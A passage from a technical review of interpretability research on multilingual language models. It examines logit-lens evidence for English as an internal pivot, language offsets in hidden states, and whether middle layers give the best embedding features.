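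They also found the rise and fall in Llama 3.2 1B, where Andrylie and colleagues had found widely shared features in the early layers. The results for the late layers are compatible. Harrasse and colleagues found a few late features that fire on at least half of a language's tokens. Their average gives such features more weight, so a few of them can lower a layer's score considerably, even if most of its features are shared.

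For the early layers, the result depends on which activations one counts. Harrasse and colleagues computed the entropy twice, once from all the sequences that activated a feature and once from the 100 that activated it most strongly. The entropy was lower with only the top 100, especially in the earliest layers, where many features respond mainly to one token but also fire on unrelated tokens in other languages. Andrylie and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which could make some early features look more widely shared than if they had counted only strong activations.

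The depth at which two languages begin to share features may reflect how the tokenizer splits their words as much as how the model processes meaning. Even a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of all five languages often split Arabic words into small fragments, and the model used its layers up to layer 3 to recombine them. For words that were single tokens, features sometimes linked translations as early as layer 0.

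### Arithmetic and code

The semantic hub hypothesis also covers inputs that are not in a human language. Wu and colleagues took the name from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines information from sight, hearing and other sources. They propose that a language model likewise maps different kinds of input with the same meaning to similar vectors.

For arithmetic, they compared 1,123 simple expressions such as "5+3" with versions in English words. Exact translations were much more similar than other pairs in the early and middle layers, but this advantage then declined to almost nothing. Much of it could come from the embeddings, where a digit and its English name are already close. A better test is whether "5+3" resembles "two plus six", which has the same value but different numbers. Such pairs were more similar than pairs with different values, but this might be because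 the numbers are close and not because the model has computed the same total. The second number in each expression had only one digit, so two sums with the same total must have first numbers within 8 of each other, as in 57+3 and 52+8, while sums with different totals can have first numbers much further apart.

Wu and colleagues controlled for shared words more carefully when they compared English sentences with a formal notation for their meaning. For a sentence in which Eleanor sells Evelyn a cake, the baseline swapped the two names in the notation, which kept the same words but made Evelyn the seller. The correct notation was still closer to the sentence in most models, though BLOOM did little better than chance.

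They could not run this kind of test on code, because they found the relation between a program and its description too loose to produce similar vectors. The evidence for code comes from the logit lens. At commas in Python lists, Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word "and" over "or" and "not", although another list item came next. Before a function's argument, these layers were closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "start" or "end", than to the number or variable that followed. These results show that the vectors for code contain something related to English words, but they are weaker evidence than a match between code and an English sentence with the same meaning would be.

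Interventions strengthen the case for code. Python's `range` function can take just an end point or both a start and an end. Wu and colleagues found 159 calls with only an end point. They added the difference between the output vectors for "start" and "end" at layer 17, about halfway up Llama-2. In up to 67% of cases, the model then wrote a call with both a start and an end.

A similar intervention on arithmetic worked in more than 90% of cases at the best setting. It made the models change the next number and then correct for the change, for example by writing "4=1+2+1" instead of "4=1+3". But Wu and colleagues intervened at layer 25 of Llama-3 and layer 30 of Llama-2, both of which have 32 layers. The result shows that English number words can steer arithmetic, but it gives no reason to think that the two share a representation in the middle layers.

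### From one model to several

All of this evidence concerns agreement within one model, and Wu and colleagues distinguish it from work on separately trained models. Two models can each represent translations identically and still arrange the meanings differently, as in the example of the football and tax remarks.

To test whether the agreement extends across models, one could average each concept's vectors over languages in every layer of two multilingual models. One could then fit a rotation between the two sets of averages on some of the concepts and check how well it matches the rest, with shuffled concepts as a baseline. If the models match because they share language-agnostic representations, the match should be best at the layers where translations agree most within each model. Pairs of models whose translations agree most at different relative depths would be especially informative,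 because they would show whether the best match depends on that agreement or only on depth. Retrieval between separately trained monolingual models is better at middle depth, which makes such a result plausible, but those models had no internal agreement between languages to compare it with.

One could also compare how models process a sentence, which does not require matching their axes. *The Same but Different* examines circuits, the connected components that carry out a task, in multilingual and monolingual models of English and Chinese. One task is to identify a sentence's indirect object, which works almost identically in the two languages. The paper reports that a multilingual model uses a single circuit for the same grammatical process in both.

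Patching would be the most demanding test. A researcher could take the average vector for "book" from one model, rotate it into another, and see whether the second model translates the word correctly. Dumas and colleagues replaced vectors at every layer from a starting point onwards, so finding out whether the middle layers are special would require replacing vectors at only a few layers at a time. The models that Harrasse and colleagues released would be convenient to start with, because they differ in training mix but have the same tokenizer and number of layers. But they also learned from much of the same text, so they would probably agree more than models from different developers.

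## Is the language of the input lost in the middle layers, or replaced by English?

If a French sentence and its English translation have similar vectors in the middle layers, the model may have dropped the language and kept only the meaning, turned the French into English, or stored the meaning in a shared form alongside a separate record of the language. Much of the evidence that models turn the input into English comes from the logit lens, so the answer depends on what that tool can detect.

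### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only after the last layer. Write $F_k$ for what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. Seen from layer $l$, the scores for the next token are then

$$\text{norm}\Big(x_l + \sum_{k>l} F_k\Big)\, W_U$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the logit lens as the same formula with the sum set to zero:

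$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = \text{norm}(x_l)\, W_U$$

This gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. The vectors have the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the calculation is always possible, whether or not the result means anything.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) made the lens important to the question of language. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of the French word "fleur". The last layer ranked the correct Chinese word first. Several layers before it, the lens gave "flower", although the prompt contained no English.

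### The English word comes first

About 90% of Llama-2's training text was English. Only 0.13% was Chinese, but that was still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens.

Wendler and colleagues used three kinds of prompt. In the translation task, the model saw four words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth word without one. In the repetition task, it saw four Chinese words, each written twice, and then a fifth written once. In the cloze task, it had to fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence, such as one describing something that grows in gardens and that people often give as a gift.

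The prompts had to make the right word and its language obvious. Many tokens belong to several languages ("an" is common in English, French and German), so Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They could then read the probabilities of each Chinese word and its translation directly from the lens. They repeated the work in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that begin with the same token as their English translation.

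On the translation and cloze tasks, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, then declined as the Chinese word's increased, rising sharply over the last five layers. All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern.

| Layers of Llama-2-70B | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Likelier word |
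|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | about 14 bits, where pure guessing gives about 15 | neither |
| 41 to 70 | 1 to 2 bits | English |
| 71 to 80 | low | Chinese |

The English phase therefore runs from about 0.5 to 0.9 of total depth. The lens detects almost nothing below that, so it can't show what language, if any, the model uses between one third and one half of total depth. Much of the other evidence for a distinctive middle comes from that range.

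On the repetition task, which shouldn't require English, the English word still tended to come first in German, French and Russian, though less clearly. In Chinese, the Chinese word rose alongside the English one or faster. Wendler and colleagues think the tokenizer may explain the difference. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. The detour through English seems to be smaller when a language has its own token for a word.

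### Translation into English, or concepts that lie near it

One could conclude that Llama-2 translates its input into English, works out the answer in English, and translates it back. Some people translate prompts into English themselves before giving them to a model, which often improves the results.

Wendler and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle layers work in a "concept space", where a vector represents an idea together with information about the context and the language required. On this account, English words lie closer to these concept vectors than Chinese words do because the model has seen much more English. The lens therefore decodes a concept as "flower", although the model never has to produce the English word. The last layers turn the concept into a word of the right language.

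They support this by measuring how much of a vector bears on the choice of the next token. For a vector $h$ and the output vectors $u_t$ of all tokens, their "token energy" $E(h)$ is given by

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The token energy of a hidden state $h$ is 100% if $h$ lies as close to the output vectors as a typical token does. In Llama-2-70B it stayed at about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as Chinese overtook English in the logit lens's output. In the layers where English led, most of $h$ therefore pointed in directions that the lens doesn't detect.

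But even at the end, when the model has settled on a Chinese word, the figure is only 30%, so a low score is apparently normal for these vectors. The rise does suggest that the last layers turn towards particular words. The low scores before the rise are weaker evidence that the model was working with something other than English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, come closer to the translation account, concluding that models make decisions about meaning in a part of the representation space nearer to English. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continues the Dutch phrase "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"). Whether a word appeared in English first seemed to depend on its part of speech, which is odd if the model translates whole sentences.

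They also steered a model's output toward a topic by adding a steering vector, a direction taken from example texts on that topic. Vectors from English texts worked better than those from texts in the output language. This evidence comes from an intervention and doesn't rely on the output matrix. But English vectors may work better because the model has read far more English, which could give it a cleaner estimate of a concept shared across languages. In Wu and colleagues' sentiment experiment, English words worked only about as well as Spanish or Chinese ones, which suggests that the advantage isn't general.

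### Why the output matrix can favour English

We can make the concept account precise with vectors of three numbers. The first number represents the concept of a flower, the second represents language (negative for English, positive for Chinese), and the output matrix ignores the third. Suppose the output vector for "flower" is (1, −1, 0) and that for its Chinese translation (0.6, 1, 0). The English word has the larger first number because English is closer to the concept.

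Suppose the middle-layer vector is (5, 0, 4). The 5 represents the concept, the 0 favours neither language, and the 4 records that the answer should be in Chinese. The lens gives the English word a score of 5 and the Chinese word a score of 3. After the softmax, this difference of 2 becomes a ratio of $e^2$, or about 7 to 1 in favour of English. If a later layer reads the 4 and adds 3 to the language coordinate, the vector becomes (5, 3, 4) and the scores become 2 and 6, which favours Chinese by about 55 to 1. The lens would show "flower" being replaced by its Chinese translation, even though no layer translated the word.

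The example shows that a model could produce the lens results without a translation step. It doesn't rule out such a step, because a model that did translate through English would produce the same results.

At most layers, the lens also predicts certain tokens too often, whatever the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many texts and compared this average with that of the model's real predictions. The two differed by 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the average predictions of Pythia-160M and the much larger Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's bias arises partly because the arrangement of the vectors drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer, the only one for which the model learned to use the output matrix.

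Belrose and colleagues didn't check whether the favoured tokens were mostly English. Even if they were, a general preference for English tokens couldn't explain why the lens outputs "flower" rather than another English word. So the middle-layer vector must contain the right concept, whichever language it is in.

Their remedy is the tuned lens, which adjusts each layer's vector before applying the output matrix:

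$$\text{TunedLens}(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(x_l A_l + b_l)$$

Training sets the matrix $A_l$ and the shift $b_l$ so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This reduces the bias and predicts text much better than the plain lens. But it creates the opposite problem for the question about English. The final prediction is Chinese, so the adjustment may learn to turn English-like vectors into Chinese words, which would hide a real detour through English. Wendler and colleagues avoided the adjustment for this reason.

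### Asking the geometry instead

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares both lenses with a method that doesn't use the output matrix. Its experiments use up to 12 decoders, mostly with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and up to 27 languages.

Their third method is a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). For each layer and each language $\ell$, it fits a bell-shaped cloud with centre $\mu_\ell$ and spread $\Sigma_\ell$ to the vectors from up to 100 example texts. It then gives a new vector $x$ the probability

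$$q(\ell \mid x) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_m \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m)}$$

of belonging to that language. The lenses show which language's words one can read out of a vector, while the GMM shows which language's texts usually produce vectors like it.

For the main comparison, Bayazit and colleagues used questions in ten languages, none of them English. They took vectors from the middle of each question, generated a short continuation from each layer through a lens, and ran a language-identification program on the result. The plain logit lens gave English much more probability than the GMM did, especially between 50% and 75% of the model's depth. In Llama-3.1, for example, the logit lens still showed a strong English component at those depths, while the GMM already favoured the language of the question. The tuned lens also shifted probability towards the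 language of the question, as Wendler and colleagues had feared.

The GMM also showed languages mixing early in the network, while the lens readings generally changed much later. In Llama-2 and the multilingual Aya-23, the GMM's confidence in any single language fell sharply near the input and recovered through the middle and late layers. In Apertus, an open model trained for many languages, confidence stayed low until it rose late in the network. OLMo-2 was an exception because its languages were well separated at almost every layer.

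The two kinds of probe often gave different languages for the same vector. In OLMo-2 and Apertus, whose developers released intermediate checkpoints, agreement between the probes stayed low throughout training. Instruction tuning made little difference, although one might expect it to push a model towards English.

Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody knows the true internal language of a vector, if it has one, so their study can't show which probe is right. They also ran no interventions. The disagreement between the probes shows that the logit lens can't be treated as a direct reading of the language a model works in, but the GMM's result isn't good evidence against English either. Suppose that at some layer every French vector were an English vector shifted by a constant amount. Because the GMM is fitted to vectors from that layer, which already include the shift, it would still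 label the French vectors French with complete confidence. It would label them English only if they moved into the region that English texts occupy.

### The language remains readable

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, tested directly whether the input language disappears. They used the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B and 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each available in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, standardised the results at each layer, and computed the centre of each language's sentence vectors. If a layer had no information about the input language, the three versions of a sentence should be about equally far from each centre.

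Sentences remained separated by language in the middle layers. At layers 1, 8 and 16, between 98% and 99% of sentences lay nearest the centre of their own language. Separation was weakest near the input rather than in the middle, with the lowest figure, 96.5%, for Spanish at layer 2. In transcripts of TED talks, it was also weakest at layers 2 and 3, where the lowest figure was 92%.

In a second test, covering about 200 languages, Martins and Dunn trained a logistic regression on each layer's sentence vectors to identify the language. Its F-score, which combines the share of a language's sentences it finds with the share of its guesses that are right, averaged 0.91 at layer 1 and 0.88 at both layer 8 and layer 16. The language was therefore as easy to identify in the middle layers as in the last.

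Averaging over all tokens probably makes the input language easier to detect in these tests, because the average can retain a trace of the sentence's words, which differ between languages. The last token's vector, which Wendler and colleagues read, might lose more of this information. The evidence also comes from a single model with only one billion parameters.

Another of their experiments shows that the centres reflect more than language. It used 70 short strings that are valid in both Portuguese and Spanish, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Martins and Dunn conclude that the model leans towards Spanish, but at layer 8, 77% of the strings lay nearest the Portuguese centre. At layer 15, every string lay nearest the French centre, even when it followed a clearly Spanish sentence. The centres came from parliamentary speeches, and by that depth they were evidently a poor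 guide to the language of short strings from the news. The result for parallel sentences avoids this problem because its centres and sentences come from the same source.

A fine-tuning experiment on a much larger model supports the same conclusion. Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, gave Qwen-3-32B instructions in English and questions in another language. The model answered in the question's language only 8% of the time on a general knowledge test. They then retrained only the last two layers, using business questions, and the figure rose to over 99% on other subjects. If the unchanged layers below had replaced the question with English and discarded its original language, the last two layers would have had no information about which language to use.

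The language of the input is therefore not lost. Martins and Dunn accept that their results do not rule out shared concepts in the same layers, and Dumas and colleagues' patching experiments suggest that such concepts exist. The remaining question is how the same vectors can carry both the input's language and concepts shared across languages.

### A constant difference between languages

Suppose a layer represents words in two dimensions, and French adds (3, 3) to every English vector.

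| | English | French | Both, after subtracting the language's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cat" | (1, 0) | (4, 3) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| "river" | (0, 1) | (3, 4) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean of the language | (0.5, 0.5) | (3.5, 3.5) | (0, 0) |

A classifier can separate the languages perfectly by adding each word's two coordinates, since the sum is 1 for both English words and 7 for both French ones. Each word's nearest neighbour is in its own language. For example, English "cat" is 1.4 away from English "river" and 4.2 away from French "cat". With Martins and Dunn's procedure, every word is also nearest its own language's centre. But once we subtract each language's mean, as in the last column, each word coincides exactly with its translation.

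The same vectors also pass the test that Wu and colleagues used to show that translations resemble each other. English "cat" has a cosine of 0.8 with French "cat" and 0.6 with French "river". Two studies could therefore both measure this layer correctly, yet one could report that it is organised by language and the other that it is language-agnostic.

The first coordinate minus the second is 1 for "cat" and −1 for "river" in both languages, so the direction (1, −1) carries the meaning, while (1, 1) carries the language. A later layer can read either direction while ignoring the other, so it wouldn't need to remove the language before using the shared meaning.

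Real models have something like this structure. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) studied XLM-R, a 12-layer encoder, in 88 languages. For each language they found the mean vector and the main directions in which its token vectors vary, typically about 335 of the 768 available. When they projected one language's vectors onto another language's subspace, the model became much worse at predicting missing words. When they first shifted that subspace to pass through the original language's mean, projecting in the middle layers harmed predictions only moderately more than using the language's own subspace did. In those layers, the languages differed mainly in their means.

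The languages' subspaces also had similar directions. In layers 6 to 11, after each language's mean was removed, the average difference between two languages was no greater than the effect of rotating a subspace by five degrees or stretching it by a factor of 1.6.

Chang and colleagues could change the language of the model's predictions by adding the difference between two languages' means. Combining this with a projection onto the new language's subspace raised the share of predicted tokens in that language from 10% to 47%, while the share in the original language fell from 75% to 21%. The language-sensitive directions stayed much the same through the middle layers. Other directions encoded a token's position or part of speech the same way in every language.

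A shift of 37 percentage points is large, but it leaves more than half of the predictions outside the new language's vocabulary, so a constant offset is only an approximation. Two languages might also fill the same subspace but assign meanings to it differently, as the two models did with the remarks about football and tax, and comparing subspaces can't rule this out. However, Chang and colleagues mention that earlier studies of multilingual encoders found it easier to match sentences with their translations after shifting the vectors using each language's mean, as the example would lead us to expect.

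In the example, French is English plus (3, 3), but English is equally French minus (3, 3), so nothing in the geometry makes either language the original. If English completely replaced French, French "cat" would move to (1, 0) and the classifier would fail. Martins and Dunn's results for Llama 3.2 1B are hard to reconcile with complete replacement, but they don't rule out that a model adds an English version of a word while keeping the original language alongside it.

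### Models trained on more balanced text

If English dominates the lens readings because it dominates the training text, it should be less prominent in models trained on a more even mix of languages. Bayazit and colleagues found roughly this when models had to translate between languages other than English.

| Model | Accuracy on a multilingual test | English words in the lens, when translating | Where the GMM names a language other than that of a question |
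|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | strong competitors across layers | English and others |
| Aya-23-8B | 40% | weaker | temporarily more English |
| Apertus-8B | 53% | weaker still | almost always others |

The increase in English for Aya-23 is notable because it doesn't depend on the output matrix. For a stretch of layers, some vectors from other languages lay closer to those of English texts. But the three models also differ in age, tokenizer and general ability, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the training mix.

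Schut and colleagues likewise found the least routing through English in the larger Aya-23-35B and the most in Gemma-2-27b, which they describe as the least multilingual of the models they studied.

Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, applied the logit lens to Aya-23-8B, Llama 3.1-8B and a version of Llama-2 further trained on Chinese. When translating from English to Chinese, Aya-23 gave noticeable probability to several languages in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target, though English was still the strongest. English was strongest in Llama 3.1 until the final layers, and Chinese was strongest through most layers of the Chinese version of Llama-2.

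That example can't establish a pivot in any of them, because the input was in English and the answer in Chinese. Across all 54 translation tasks, the language of the answer significantly affected the readings for 12 of 13 languages, compared with 7 for the language of the input. This is expected from a tool that reads every vector as a prediction of the next word.

Results from Qwen-3-32B and Bloom-7.1B give further evidence that sharing doesn't require English. Tamo and colleagues applied the lens to both models and also measured similarity directly. In Qwen, the decoded words were mostly English until about layer 55, whatever the language of the prompt, while in Bloom, English stayed below 10%. But in both models, prompts and their translations had very similar vectors in the middle layers, with cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 in Bloom and mostly above 0.95 in Qwen.

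There are two reasons for caution. Tamo and colleagues report no baseline for unrelated prompts, which can also have high cosines. The lens is also unreliable for the Bloom family. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of a Bloom model, the lens's top prediction was often the last input token. Bloom's strong readings for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese in its first ten layers could therefore be repetitions of the input. The middle layers are better evidence, because the readings for these languages weakened there without English replacing them.

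### What would decide between the two accounts

Researchers could test the two accounts by removing the English word. At a layer where the lens shows "flower", they could delete the direction that distinguishes the output vector for "flower" from those for its translations, leaving the part they have in common. The model should often fail to produce the Chinese word if the English word is a step in the calculation, but should usually still produce it if the English word is a by-product of a nearby concept. Deleting an unrelated direction of the same size would serve as a control.

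Another test could use a distinction that English doesn't make. German "wissen" and "kennen" correspond roughly to French "savoir" and "connaître", but English uses "know" for both. A model that translated from German to French through English alone would lose the difference. A proper test would have to block later layers from attending to the German word once the lens shows "know", because they could otherwise recover the distinction from that word. If the model still produced the right French verb, the vector must have contained more than the English word.

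Changing the training text would show how much the answer depends on English. Harrasse and colleagues' models would again be suitable. The one trained without English still showed a middle peak in sharing, though it can't be working in English. But models with a dominant language may use it as a pivot while models without one work differently, so the deletion test would have to be run on the whole series.

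## Are middle layers the best source of features for other tasks?

A layer that represents translations similarly may still be poor for judging whether a film review is favourable or whether two questions mean the same thing. Two studies from 2019 established the practice of testing usefulness layer by layer. Nelson Liu and colleagues trained probes on each layer of several early language models. In recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, the higher layers were more specialised for the model's own training task. Transformers such as BERT showed no steady trend, and their middle layers often gave the best features for other tasks. Ian Tenney and colleagues found that, moving up through BERT's layers, probes could first identify parts of speech, then grammatical structure, then who does what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same person or thing. But BERT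 is an encoder, so these results may not hold for decoders.

### Thirty-two tasks at every layer

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test on newer models. The models included two decoder families, Pythia and Llama 3; BERT; Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention; and LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 adapted to produce sentence vectors. They were tested on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, a standard collection for comparing such vectors.

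Each task needs one vector per text, usually the average of a layer's token vectors. Only the layer that supplies the vectors varies.

In ten of the tasks, the benchmark then trains a logistic regression on labelled examples, for instance to sort tweets by sentiment or bank customers' questions by topic. The other 22 rely on the distances between vectors. Six of these group nearby texts and check the groups against known topics, four rank candidate texts by their similarity to a query, three classify pairs of texts by whether they mean the same thing, and nine compare the similarity of two sentences' vectors with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are.

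In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. Averaged over tasks, the gain ranged from 2% to 16% depending on the model, and the best layer was often near half depth. The table gives the averages that Skean and colleagues print, including those from an earlier paper, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Representation Matter?*

| Model | Paper | Last layer | Best layer | Gain in points |
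|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 2024 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 2025 | 45.5 | 52.0 | 6.5 |
| Mamba-130M | 2024 | 46.9 | 50.9 | 4.0 |
| LLM2Vec-8B | 2024 | 64.7 | 66.8 | 2.1 |
| LLM2Vec-8B | 2025 | 63.9 | 66.3 | 2.4 |

The last layer of Pythia-410M scored 4.3 points lower in the second paper than in the first, although both describe 32 tasks from the same benchmark. That difference is larger than the gain the first paper reports from choosing a better layer, so evaluation details seem to matter about as much as the choice of layer.

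Skean and colleagues found that middle layers had no advantage in most image models. Probes for recognising objects became more accurate all the way to the last layer in every model except AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image. This exception suggests that next-item prediction makes the last layer less useful for other tasks, but AIM's successor, which predicts both image patches and text, had no middle peak.

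### Picking the best layer after seeing the scores

The "best layer" in the table is the one that scores highest on the tasks' own labels. In Pythia-410M, the last layer is compared with 23 others. If all 24 were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the last layer would score highest on one task out of 24, and an earlier layer would score highest on the other 96%. Skean and colleagues' 2024 paper reports that an earlier layer scores highest on 96.6% of tasks for this model, which is not by itself evidence that earlier layers are better.

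The size of the gain says more. If the layers' scores contain independent random errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of 24 will on average be about $1.95\sigma$ too high. For a task with 2,000 test items and accuracy near 50%,

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{2000}} \approx 1.1 \text{ points}$$

so choosing the best layer separately for each task could add about 2.2 points by chance alone. Choosing one layer for all 32 tasks would add only about 0.4 points, because most of the errors would average out. The true figures are probably lower, since all layers face the same test items and tend to fail on the same ones.

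Chance therefore can't explain Pythia's 6.5-point gain. It could explain much of LLM2Vec's gain, but only if the layer was chosen separately for each task.

The best layer may also differ between tasks. Someone with a new task has to find the right layer, so it is too optimistic to report a score as if they already knew it. Choosing the layer on one set of labelled examples and reporting its score on another avoids this problem. To test whether any fixed depth beats the last layer in general, one could also choose a depth using half of the tasks and test it on the rest. In a 2025 conference talk, Skean and colleagues advised people to try layers between 20% and 70% of depth. That range is half the network, so they don't seem to have found one depth that works everywhere.

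### Choosing a layer without labels

Skean and colleagues also tried to choose a layer without using the tasks' labels. One of their measures, DiME, corrupts each text twice by splitting some words and replacing some letters. It then compares the match between the two versions' vectors to the match between randomly paired vectors. InfoNCE uses the same corrupted texts but measures how hard it is to pick out a text's other version from a batch. Dataset entropy measures how evenly the vectors for many texts spread over the available directions.

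| How the layer was chosen | Pythia-410M | LLM2Vec-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Always the last | 45.5 | 63.9 |
| Lowest DiME | 48.5 | 60.0 |
| Lowest InfoNCE | 46.2 | 64.3 |
| Lowest dataset entropy | 48.1 | 50.4 |
| Best score on the tasks' labels | 52.0 | 66.3 |

Skean and colleagues claim that choosing a layer by DiME improves Pythia-410M's average score by 3%. In the table this is 3.0 points, nearly half the gain from choosing the layer using labels. On LLM2Vec, however, choosing by DiME did 3.9 points worse than using the last layer, and choosing by entropy did 13.5 points worse. Only InfoNCE helped in both models, by less than a point. In their talk, Skean and colleagues promised a 5% to 10% improvement from picking the layer with the lowest entropy. Pythia's score of 48.1 is 5.7% higher than its 45.5, so they may have been expressing the same kind of result as a ratio.

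The rule for DiME is also odd because it picks the layer where DiME is lowest. Skean and colleagues explained in 2024 that a high DiME means a text's vector survives corruption well, which sounds desirable. In Pythia-410M, layers with lower DiME scored higher on the benchmark, so the choice of the lowest value may have come from the benchmark scores, which the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. This would also help explain why the rule fails on LLM2Vec. In BERT, different measures tracked task scores best.

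### Models trained to use their last layer

People who need sentence vectors now rarely take them from an ordinary chatbot. As *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) notes, developers build embedding models by adapting decoder-only language models. A common method is contrastive training, with a loss such as

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(x_i,\,x_i^{+})/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(x_i,\,x_j^{+})/\tau}}$$

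Here $x_i$ is the vector for one text and $x_i^{+}$ is the vector for a matching text, such as a paraphrase. The sum covers all the matching texts in the batch, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss penalises non-matching texts whose vectors are close to $x_i$. The loss is small when each text is closer to its own match than to the other texts' matches. Developers usually compute it from the last layer's vectors, so the training improves the same vectors that earlier training had specialised for next-token prediction.

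LLM2Vec is a model of this kind, and its middle layers have an advantage of 2.4 points, compared with 6.5 for Pythia-410M. But LLM2Vec is also about twenty times larger than Pythia-410M and much newer, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of contrastive training. A better comparison would score every layer of Llama-3-8B before and after the adaptation. Still, the difference is in the expected direction and suggests that the most useful layer depends more on what a model was trained to do than on how deep the layer is.

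Even where features from middle layers are only as good as those from the last layer, they take less computation to produce. A program that uses the vectors from layer 12 of a 24-layer model can stop there and save about half the computation.

### Peak or plateau

The averages of Skean and colleagues peak in the middle layers and then fall, so later layers are worse for their tasks on average. The accuracy of Cheng and colleagues' sentiment and toxicity classifiers rises until the middle layers and then stays level, so those layers are only the first where the information is easy to read.

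This may be partly because most of the benchmark's tasks rely on distances between vectors. Suppose a vector's first coordinate represents a remark's mood, +3 for cheerful and −3 for gloomy, at both the middle and last layers. The second coordinate, which helps predict the next word, is +1 or −1 at the middle layer but +10 or −10 at the last.

| | Cosine: both cheerful, different next words | Cosine: one cheerful and one gloomy, same next word | Accuracy of the best linear classifier for mood |
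|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.80 | −0.80 | 100% |
| Last layer | −0.83 | 0.83 | 100% |

A classifier can ignore the large second coordinate, so its accuracy stays level from the middle layer to the last. Cosine similarity includes that coordinate, so remarks group by mood in the middle layer but not in the last. The last layer still contains all the information about mood, and subtracting or rescaling the large coordinate would restore its score.

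Skean and colleagues could check this by plotting their ten classification tasks separately from the 22 others. If the explanation is right, performance should fall less after the middle layers on the classification tasks than on the others. It might still fall somewhat, because a large irrelevant coordinate can also reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained on few examples. Cheng and colleagues also used larger models and the last token's vector, and either could contribute to the difference.

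Tests on newer models don't settle whether middle layers provide the best features. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on four instruction-tuned models to tell which of 16 categories, such as logical reasoning or spatial navigation, a prompt belonged to. Accuracy fell in the late layers of Mistral-7B, but Bouwens presents this drop as a peculiarity of that model. In all four models, some categories became readable earlier than others, but the exact order depended on how Bouwens scaled the vectors. The order after standardising each coordinate had a rank correlation of only 0.287 with the order from the raw vectors, and 0.101 with the order from vectors scaled to the same length. Because there were only 215 prompts, about 13 per category, Bouwens compares early, middle and late stages and doesn't rank single layers.

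A different kind of measurement shows a pattern more like a plateau than a peak. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a series of worked examples and looked for directions that stayed the same when the examples changed. In all the models examined, including Llama-3.1 70B, a shared set of directions appeared in the middle-to-late layers and persisted in the layers after that. The set appeared at a greater relative depth in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.

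### What a probe's success shows

Later layers can't contain more information about the input than earlier ones. Each layer computes its output only from the layer below, so for any label $Y$ and the full set of token vectors $X_l$ at layer $l$,

$$I(Y; X_{l+1}) \le I(Y; X_l)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The text itself reveals the most. When a probe does better on layer 12 than on layer 2, the layers in between have rearranged the information into a form that a small classifier can use. (A single token's vector can gain information with depth, because attention brings it in from other tokens.)

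A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. For parts of speech, they gave each word a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so that "river" might always count as a verb. Neither grammar nor meaning predicts such tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising which word has which. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

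$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Correcting for memorisation can change which layer looks best. In ELMo, a recurrent model from 2018, probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, but much more selective on the second. Early layers clearly encode the input word, which makes memorising easier. For tasks that depend on particular words, uncorrected accuracy may therefore make the early layers look better than they are.

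A control task tests the probe, so it can't show whether the model uses what the probe has found. In the example above, a probe would read mood from the last layer perfectly even if the unembedding matrix gave that coordinate zero weight. Only an intervention can test for use. When Usama and Chang removed information about whether an answer would be right, few answers changed. Switching off a single attention head changed up to 63% of answers in one model, so the answers were not simply hard to change. But a model can carry the same information in several directions, so deleting only the ones a probe relies on may leave a copy in the others.

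The vectors work equally well in a search engine whether or not the language model uses the information in them. But whether the model uses it does matter if one wants to infer from the usefulness of certain layers that models process language in a common way.

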